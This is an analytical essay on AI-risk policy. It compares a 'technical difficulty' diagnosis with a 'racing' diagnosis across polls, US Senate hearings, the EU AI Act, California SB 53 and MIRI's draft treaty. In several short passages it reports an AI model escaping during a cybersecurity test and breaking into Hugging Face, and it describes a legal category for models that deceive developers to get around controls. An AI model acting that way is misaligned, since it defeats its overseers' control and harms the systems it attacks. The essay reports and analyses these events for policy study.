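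Most of this concerned bias and similar harms, so it doesn't show what the interviewees would blame for a catastrophe. Some didn't want to discuss one. Sergio said that when he heard "catastrophic" or similar words, "I switch off completely". The last interviews also took place in 2023, before lab employees publicly accused their employers of silencing them. Still, reporters call people like these for explanations, and many of the interviewees described harm that no one was clearly responsible for.

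Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can change as it spreads. An advocate says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly, but the audience remembers only the first part, and investors and entrepreneurs see an opportunity in it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often warnings change in this way. But if they are right, the most prominent advocate of the difficulty diagnosis helped bring about one of the companies that other advocates now blame for racing.

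### What moves readers

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported a randomized trial testing which harms from AI make people want to act. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about various harms, then measured how willing they were to do something about them. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

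Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran a similar test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

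The two studies' results match on extinction but differ on jobs, which led in America but scored only moderately in Britain. The studies used different countries, wording and measures, and the American method ranks messages against each other but does not measure how many people would act.

Both teams compared harms rather than culprits, so their results don't show that the difficulty diagnosis is unpersuasive or that the racing diagnosis would do better. Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages failed because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. Another possible reason, based on Gamson's theory, is that an abstract extinction has no villain. The children theme, by contrast, reminded people in focus groups of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after long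 conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve both a vivid harm and an identifiable company, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the theme's effect.

Researchers could test how people respond to each diagnosis by keeping the harm the same and changing only the cause. Half the participants could read that AI may kill everyone because nobody knows how to control it, and the other half that it may do so because companies are hurrying. The researchers could then compare how angry each group was and how willing to write to a politician.

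Polls on trust come a little closer to the question of blame. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of these, 42% believed that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they did. The 42% should be receptive to the recklessness version, but they could have been thinking of privacy or addictive apps, and many respondents brought up social media companies and their leaders as a problem. Distrust of developers also doesn't rule out the difficulty diagnosis, since a person can believe that the companies are careless and that nobody could make the technology safe anyway.

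Other polls measure concern about the danger or support for a remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various surveys say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. They could want such rules because they think making AI safe is hard, because they think the companies are rushing, or because they want their data protected.

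## Which diagnosis did governments and legislators take up?

Officials may borrow a diagnosis's words, accept its account of the cause, or go further and act on it through laws or spending. By the end of 2026, the European Union had written the technical difficulty diagnosis into binding law. In Washington, the word "race" was very common, but officials mostly used it to argue against slowing down.

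### Six hearings in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026) analyzed all 15 hours of them in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found three assumptions that industry witnesses repeatedly voiced and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI serves a national purpose.

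Legislators tended to repeat claims about AI's benefits without the qualifications. Sam Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's evidence is weaker on who influenced whom. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the idea from Dally's testimony. Leach also chose which quotations to include, so they show that people voiced these assumptions but not how often.

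Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's counts conflict. The methods section and the appendix both give 21 witnesses, while a later passage refers to ten industry representatives out of 16. In the appendix, Leach assigns eight of the 21 to industry alone. Including people who also have another affiliation raises the total to 11, and adding former employees raises it to 13. The larger totals include two witnesses who were not there to speak for the industry: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted governments to ban powerful AI that isn't convincingly safe, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and signed the employees' open letter of June 2024.

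### What three witnesses blamed

Leach didn't ask what the witnesses thought made AI dangerous. The Senate hearing of 25 July 2023 is the best place to find out, because all three witnesses had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which named no cause, and at the hearing they had to be more specific.

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, traced the danger to "our current lack of understanding of how to control AGI systems". His older worry was that people would give a machine the wrong objective. He added that language models may absorb goals from the human writing they imitate, and that nobody can find out which goals. On competition, he estimated that AI able to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth about $14 quadrillion, and compared this prize to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer.

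Russell still held the companies responsible. He told the senators that developers might say it was too hard to stop their models from defaming people or helping terrorists, and said, "This is no excuse." He wanted regulators to take any system that broke rules against such behavior off the market until its maker could show that it would never happen again. He estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into startups building AGI, and no government agency could match that. A company that might go out of business over a recall would have to spend some of its own money on understanding its systems.

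Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared choosing a goal for an AI to writing a contract with another company. No contract can anticipate every circumstance, so the contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Bengio told the senators that this technical problem "is unsolved". He listed four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match people's intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Competition isn't on the list, but he warned elsewhere that a "gold rush" into generative AI might speed up progress, and that defensive research needed international oversight to avoid an arms race among governments or corporations.

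Dario Amodei was mainly worried about people misusing AI, especially to make biological weapons, within two or three years. But Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, also recommended compulsory safety tests, though he admitted they could slow AI development substantially. He recommended them because he thought AI systems were hard to control "even where safety is prioritized", which attributes the problem to technical difficulty rather than carelessness. He mentioned racing only to encourage it, hoping companies would race to be the first able to deploy future systems safely. At the hearing he said he didn't want to "call out" any company, since all of them were trying their best.

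Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked each witness what Congress should do right now. Russell wanted a regulatory agency and the power to remove dangerous systems from the market, Bengio wanted as much investment in safety as in capability, and Amodei wanted a system of tests and audits. None of them asked for a pause, though Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter four months before the hearing. One reason senators didn't take up the case for slowing down may be that the two witnesses best placed to make it hardly did.

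### Blumenthal's gold rush

Only Blumenthal raised the idea of a pause, and he dismissed it. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he said of the experts who wanted one, "I don't think it's gonna happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush in the Wild West, with everyone trying to get to the gold, no rules and few law enforcers. He may have taken the image from Bengio's written testimony, which he had read.

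Leach rightly quotes this remark as an example of treating AI as inevitable. But Blumenthal later used the same image to make the racing diagnosis himself. Discussing why voluntary promises weren't enough, he said that economic pressure has consequences and "companies can cut corners. Again, the gold rush." He also came close to the recklessness version when he complained that Meta had released the first version of its Llama model "with not much consideration of risk" and suggested that business decisions had driven the company.

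Blumenthal therefore accepted the pause letter's account of the cause but rejected its remedy. His comparison helps to explain this, since a gold rush needs a sheriff, and nobody expects the miners to dig more slowly. He wanted licenses for companies doing high-risk work, outside testing, and a regulator that would act as a "cop on the AI beat". These proposals are hard to reconcile with Leach's claim that Blumenthal wasn't willing to consider limits on the companies' power, although they did not become law.

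Hawley also blamed the companies, but for concentrating power and underpaying workers rather than for racing. He asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, condemned the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI, and described a world in which one to three corporations control AI as "the true nightmare". A single company with no rivals would also fit that description. For its last hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", in September 2024, the subcommittee invited former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024).

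Four senators adopted some of the vocabulary of the difficulty diagnosis, but their main proposal was to fund more AI. In December 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The title included MIRI's term "alignment", and MIRI's chief executive was among the guests. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, recalls telling the participants that coming AI systems were different and that the playbook of the last 50 years wouldn't work. The following May the same four senators published a roadmap for AI policy, which most prominently recommended raising federal spending on AI innovation outside defense to at least $32 billion a year.

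### What official texts name as the cause

Governments came closest to a common diagnosis at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of serious, even catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and attributed the risk to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these control problems arise partly because people don't fully understand what the models can do. They were in effect blaming technical difficulty, and they did not list competition between companies or countries among the causes.

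The same ten words appear in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law, attributes them to "international approaches". It also lists factors that affect the risk from general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These include a model's reliability, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how its developer releases it, but not the pressure on developers to hurry. The Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide the most capable of these models. This is consistent with the technical cause that European legislators named, because someone has to test the models.

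The scientists who advise governments have gone further. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, was written by a large international group of experts chaired by Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, divides the obstacles to managing AI risk into technical and institutional ones. The technical obstacles include unpredictable new abilities and tests that don't reliably show how a model will behave in use. The institutional ones include the pace of development, which can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. The report therefore names both causes, but the governments that commissioned it don't have to agree with it.

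Al Jazeera reported that in November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His proposal would suit either diagnosis. Independent experts could check whether a system is safe, and rules that applied to every country would reduce the fear of falling behind.

### The view from the states

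American states have been more active in regulating AI than Congress, but the committees they set up to study AI barely mentioned either diagnosis. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks in all 18 reports that these committees had published with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The table gives the categories most relevant here.

| Risk | Share of research papers that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
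|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

With 18 reports, 5% means one report. The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Three reports would be 16.7%, so the table's figure is probably correct. The gaps for cyberattacks and for AI with its own goals are statistically significant, but Migineishvili and colleagues don't mark the gap for competition as significant.

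The comparison is a little unfair to the states because the repository draws on papers written to list the risks of AI, while many committees had to advise on chatbots for public services or on training workers. Most of the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents had broken into any computer systems. Half of the reports do express concern that nobody can see how AI systems reach their results, which is part of the difficulty diagnosis, but the committees connected this problem to biased decisions and never to a machine with its own goals.

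Eleven of the committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work. Arkansas wanted to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation", Massachusetts compared AI to the space race, and New Jersey warned that the learning curve was too steep to allow delay. These states saw a race as something to enter. Migineishvili and colleagues, like Leach, found that officials treated AI as unstoppable and largely left out the option of slowing or refusing it.

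### How the racing diagnosis was turned around

Officials in Washington agreed with advocates that there is a race, but they saw it as a race between countries and thought the danger was losing to China rather than the race itself.

Axios reported that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". He spoke in the same week that Jakub Pachocki and Jacob Coxon were warning about the race from inside the companies. The Trump administration had already titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

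This reversal also changes who is to blame. If the race is between Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies are at fault or at least trapped in it, but if it is between America and China, they are competing on America's behalf and anyone who tries to slow them down is helping China. Gamson had seen a similar substitution when reporters blamed the Japanese for the decline of American steel.

Bessent's argument applies the competitive-pressure version of the racing diagnosis to countries instead of companies, and it depends on two premises. Katja Grace's two-player game helps to test the first, that losing would be ruinous. In the game, if China is certain to build AI, America is better off building it too unless the chance that AI destroys everything is above 90%. This high threshold seems to support Bessent, but it depends on the game's assumption that a defeated player loses everything, which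 is what "nothing else matters" amounts to. If America lost only two of its ten units in defeat, the threshold would fall to 50%.

The other premise is that China won't pause. This is a serious objection to the people Bessent was answering, who want America to stop alone. It is a weaker reply to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since they asked for tools that would let all the leading countries slow down together. Whether China would agree is unknown, and officials who assume it would refuse have little reason to ask. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but the Chinese critic who dismissed Silicon Valley's talk of brakes made a similar argument for China to keep its own pace.

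At the July 2023 hearing, Russell told Blumenthal that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China. He had just been there, and companies mostly built inferior copies of American systems. Of 50 leading AI startups at an event in Tianjin, he thought about 40 sold mainly to state security. His assessment is much less reassuring now that a Chinese model can nearly match Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

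The rivalry with China does not have to lead to Bessent's conclusion. In 2023 Amodei also wanted America to stay ahead, and told the senators that giving up AI would hand its power to adversaries. But he recommended keeping advanced chips and models out of the wrong hands so that America would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He wanted to use the lead to improve safety, whereas Bessent's argument is only about keeping it.

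Members of both parties make this argument. At the first Senate hearing, the Democrat Chris Coons worried that China was building the values of its Communist Party into AI, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets. Hawley, a Republican, wanted to separate American supply chains from China's at every point. Fewer members of Congress take the opposite view. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on building AI data centers, which he said were powering an "unregulated sprint". He wanted to slow the race mostly so that democracy could catch up and the benefits wouldn't all go to the richest 1%. The difficulty of alignment played little part in his case.

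### How far each diagnosis got

The table shows the furthest stage each diagnosis reached in the bodies discussed here.

| | Difficulty diagnosis | Racing diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearings and forum, 2023–24 | Cause | Cause, in Blumenthal's remarks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Cause | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Action | None |
| State committee reports | None | Cause, in one report of 18 |
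| Trump administration, 2025–26 | Cause, with research as the remedy | Word, with the conclusion reversed |

Although it comes from an administration determined to win a race, *Winning the Race*, in the last row, acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this makes it risky to rely on AI where lives are at stake. It recommends research on interpretability and control. A government can fund such research without slowing down, so the mild form of the difficulty diagnosis is compatible with racing. MIRI's form, in which nobody should build superintelligence until the problem is solved, appears in none of these official texts.

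Diplomacy probably also favored the diagnosis of technical difficulty. American and Chinese ministers can both sign a statement about unintended problems of control without accusing each other. A statement about reckless competition would have given each side reason to ask whom the other was blaming.

### Did the companies plant the idea?

Some critics think that officials took up the wrong fear, and that the industry wanted them to. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a German organization that studies automated decisions. He contrasts AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse by exaggerating a future danger, so that present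 harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control that danger.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and motive. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, European legislators were negotiating an AI Act that was aimed at present harms and threatened the companies' profits. Elon Musk and other executives signed the letter, but none of them paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in America. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting to plan it.

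The companies had a motive, and they did lobby. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had worked to weaken the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. But OpenAI sought lighter rules by playing down the danger, telling European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system.

Events in Europe don't fit the theory well either. The Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them, along with the wording about alignment, when talk of extinction was at its loudest. If the companies meant the warnings to spare them regulation, the plan failed in the one place where legislators acted on them. When France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with codes of conduct in November 2023, they argued that Europe needed to compete. The Commission also cited competitiveness two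 years later, in its best-known proposal to loosen the Act.

The warnings are also older than the companies, since Yudkowsky was making them in 2006, when there was no industry to protect. Executives may still have found them useful later. But some insiders have clearly meant what they said, as Coxon showed by giving up his unvested Anthropic stock.

The state reports are another test of whether companies steered officials by talking about runaway AI. If they did, that talk should appear in the reports where companies had the most access. None of the 18 reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals, even though industry supplied 19 of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report and Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. The reports do contain the promise of growth and the belief that AI can't be stopped, two of the three assumptions that Leach found industry witnesses voicing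 in the Senate.

The third assumption, national purpose, has probably helped the companies more than talk of extinction has. Dally told senators that they had to weigh safety against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Amodei accepted a slowdown but raised the threat from adversaries in the same testimony. Three years later, Amodei asked for that slowdown more urgently, and the Treasury secretary responded by pointing to China.

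## Whom does each diagnosis ask the law to regulate?

Each diagnosis of AI risk suggests different parties for the law to regulate. If nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, it hardly matters who builds one, so the law should cover anyone who can, including companies, universities, governments, and developers who publish a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work) for others to download. But a legislator who accepts the same premise could instead decide that rules are pointless until scientists know what to require, and fund research without regulating anyone.

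Under the recklessness version, the law would target fewer companies, only those that behaved badly, with penalties large enough to hurt them. Someone who holds the competitive-pressure version would expect this to fail, because a rival would take the place of any company that was punished. On that view, the law would have to bind every rival at once, perhaps in several countries, and might have to let companies make agreements that competition law forbids.

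Most existing laws and drafts bind a few large developers. Those developers are on all three lists, so a law's main target is weak evidence of the diagnosis behind it, and its exemptions and penalties are better evidence.

### Two California bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated any "person that performs the initial training of a covered model", meaning a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations) and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the bill's official digest on LegiPlex. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. A duty of care enforced through lawsuits fits the view that companies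 are careless.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is close to the difficulty diagnosis, which holds that a model can be dangerous whatever the size of its developer. That argument would normally support a wider law, but Newsom used it to reject a narrow one. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

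SB 53, also by Wiener, is mainly about disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to check their claims. In the law's opening findings, legislators attribute catastrophic risk to malicious use and malfunction, and warn that AI could pose such risk unless developers work with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". This implies that care would be enough, which contradicts the difficulty diagnosis. The legislators don't mention a race, and they hope transparency will advance "competition", which is the source of the danger according to the racing diagnosis.

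The bill became narrower in the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the changes Wiener accepted to address opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

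### SB 53 applied to three developers

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

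Engineers often estimate the operations in a model's main training run as six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, that it learns from. Take three invented developers:

- A large lab trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and reinforcement learning adds another 0.3 × 10²⁶. The lab's revenue was $20 billion.
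- A small firm trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its revenue was $40 million.
- A university trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Its revenue was $8 billion.

| Developer | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Over $500 million? | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Yes | Yes | Large frontier developer |
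| Small firm | No | No | Not covered |
| University | No | Yes | Not covered |

The large lab must publish a safety framework and follow it, assess catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That maximum is 0.005% of this lab's annual revenue. In the model by Askell and colleagues, a fine made care worthwhile only when it was large compared with the gain from carelessness. A lab this size could easily gain more than $1 million by releasing an AI model a day early.

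The law exempts the small firm because its model is small. If investors paid for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the firm would become a frontier developer despite its low revenue. It would have to publish a basic transparency report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework, and the law's penalty clause covers only large developers. A startup with billions in funding but no revenue could therefore build a model as powerful as the large lab's under much lighter duties.

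The university is also outside the law only because its model is too small. The definitions don't exempt universities, and this one's revenue is far above the threshold, so it would probably count as a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model.

The law would not cover the firm or the university if either downloaded someone else's frontier model and retrained it to remove its safeguards. To count as a frontier developer, an organization must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and this kind of retraining takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who blames technical difficulty would see this as a serious gap, while someone who accepts the recklessness version would mind it less, since neither is one of the companies at fault.

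### When strong models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. If the large lab in the example used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model that could do everything its old one could, the new model would not be a frontier model under SB 53. If the lab had never trained a model with more operations than that, the law would not cover the lab either, whatever its revenue.

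The disclosure shows that a model below the compute threshold may be as capable as one above it. Compute still has some use as a marker of danger, since no hobbyist can afford 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But as methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about two years of progress.

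Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. He said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold.

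A lower compute threshold might not have been enough in that case. State officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Those three would not have covered the break-in even if the model had been trained with 10²⁷ operations. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue over whether that describes a model that escaped during a cybersecurity test.

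Treaties that rely on counting chips would be less effective if frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about a proposal called Plan A. Plan A's supporters reasoned that governments could safely publish improvements in training methods while monitoring every cluster of chips big enough to use them. With lower compute requirements, smaller, unmonitored clusters would become dangerous sooner. One commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

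Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed in another reply, because "most" Claude models doesn't mean all. He guessed that Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many. If so, 10²⁶ would still be roughly the minimum for a model that strong, at least for now.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should single out companies, for example those that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They considered a model's training compute a poor guide to its risk, partly because newer models become more capable by doing more computation when they answer. They also argued that much of the danger comes from what a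 company does as a whole, such as how it guards its models' weights and uses unreleased models in its own research.

This approach suits both versions of the racing diagnosis, since companies are the ones racing and deciding how careful to be. It also deals with efficient models, because a large lab would remain covered however little compute its next model took. It suits the difficulty diagnosis badly, because a small team that found a cheap way to build something dangerous would be free to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reason for confidence is that the most advanced systems have so far come from developers that spend heavily.

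SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train big models and bases the heavier duties on their revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts too, which makes it harder for a company to escape those duties by putting its lab in a separate subsidiary.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose to regulate how each company uses all of its chips. A company would log every job that runs on them and publish the share of its computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, limits reduce that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers. They think additional safeguards could let auditors limit the error in these figures to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. The rule would not depend on the size of any one training run. A company with better methods could still get further on its 20%, so progress would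 slow by less than the drop in computing power.

### New York and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act also began with large companies. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Unlike California's law, it exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. That exemption makes sense if the danger comes from companies hurrying for profit, but not if nobody can control the technology, since academics couldn't control it either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely. Illinois followed in 2026, becoming the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

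The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering everyone. A provider is any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market, whether or not the model is free. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. Publishers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. The large lab in the example could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million.

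This broad scope matches the technical cause that European legislators named. But they excluded military AI and models developed solely for scientific research, and the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is therefore debatable how far the Act covers an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

### A treaty that reaches the university

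MIRI's researchers followed the difficulty diagnosis much further in the draft treaty they published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would bind states, led by the United States and China, which would then regulate everyone within their borders. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which many university departments could afford, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. States would also ban some research, because better methods would let people build dangerous systems with less compute.

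The table applies these rules to the developers from the earlier example, along with the large lab's more efficient model.

| Model | Operations | SB 53 | EU systemic-risk rules | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab's first model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Presumed covered | Banned |
| Large lab's efficient model | 8 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Presumed covered | Banned |
| Small firm's model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not presumed covered | Banned |
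| University's model | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not covered | Not presumed covered | Allowed, with monitoring |

MIRI's draft has no revenue threshold and no exemption for careful developers, which is consistent with MIRI's view that nobody can build superintelligence safely. Its ban on research also makes it less vulnerable than Plan A to the news about Claude's training. But enforcing the draft would require governments to inspect small clusters of chips worldwide and restrict what scientists may study. This would certainly cause harm, and the danger it is meant to prevent is disputed.

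### Binding the rivals together

Amodei's two proposals of 2026 lie between SB 53 and a ban. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, argued that transparency was no longer enough and proposed rules modeled on aircraft regulation. Every model above a compute threshold would have to pass an independent body's tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. By November, Amodei also wanted evaluators inside the labs, government power to stop risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

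The change from blocking releases to blocking training matters for the racing diagnosis because a rule about releases doesn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is where Amodei now thinks the race is most dangerous. A compulsory wait addresses this directly. It would also put each company at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone, because its American rivals would have to wait too.

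Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the proposals in its chief executive's essays. According to The Next Web's description of the version Politico published in October, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent, evaluators would have needed no license, and some state laws would have lapsed. The bill would essentially have let companies proceed until the government proved a danger, whereas pilots can't fly a new kind of aircraft until its maker proves it safe.

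OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on ability instead of compute. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and move each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested measuring this by *pretraining loss*, roughly how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows. A lab could therefore make its models much more capable while staying within the limit. The limits would also bind only the labs that accepted them.

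Any such agreement could break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of the worst kinds. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard an argument much like the racing diagnosis. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that fear, holding that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that anyone who wanted an exception for an industry should ask Congress.

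Labs could probably share test results or write safety standards together, since courts judge such cooperation more leniently. A joint promise to delay stronger models would be legally riskier. Congress could pass an exemption from competition law, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from competition claims when they carry out certain government-approved voluntary agreements. Companies could also slow down separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's original idea as one that labs could adopt "individually", each committing itself to the common limits. That would carry less legal risk, but no company would have any assurance that its rivals would slow down too.

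A company that blames competitive pressure might ask for a law that compels it and its rivals to slow down, or only for permission to agree with them on a slowdown. With permission alone, the companies would decide how much to slow down, and could also use their meetings to agree on prices.

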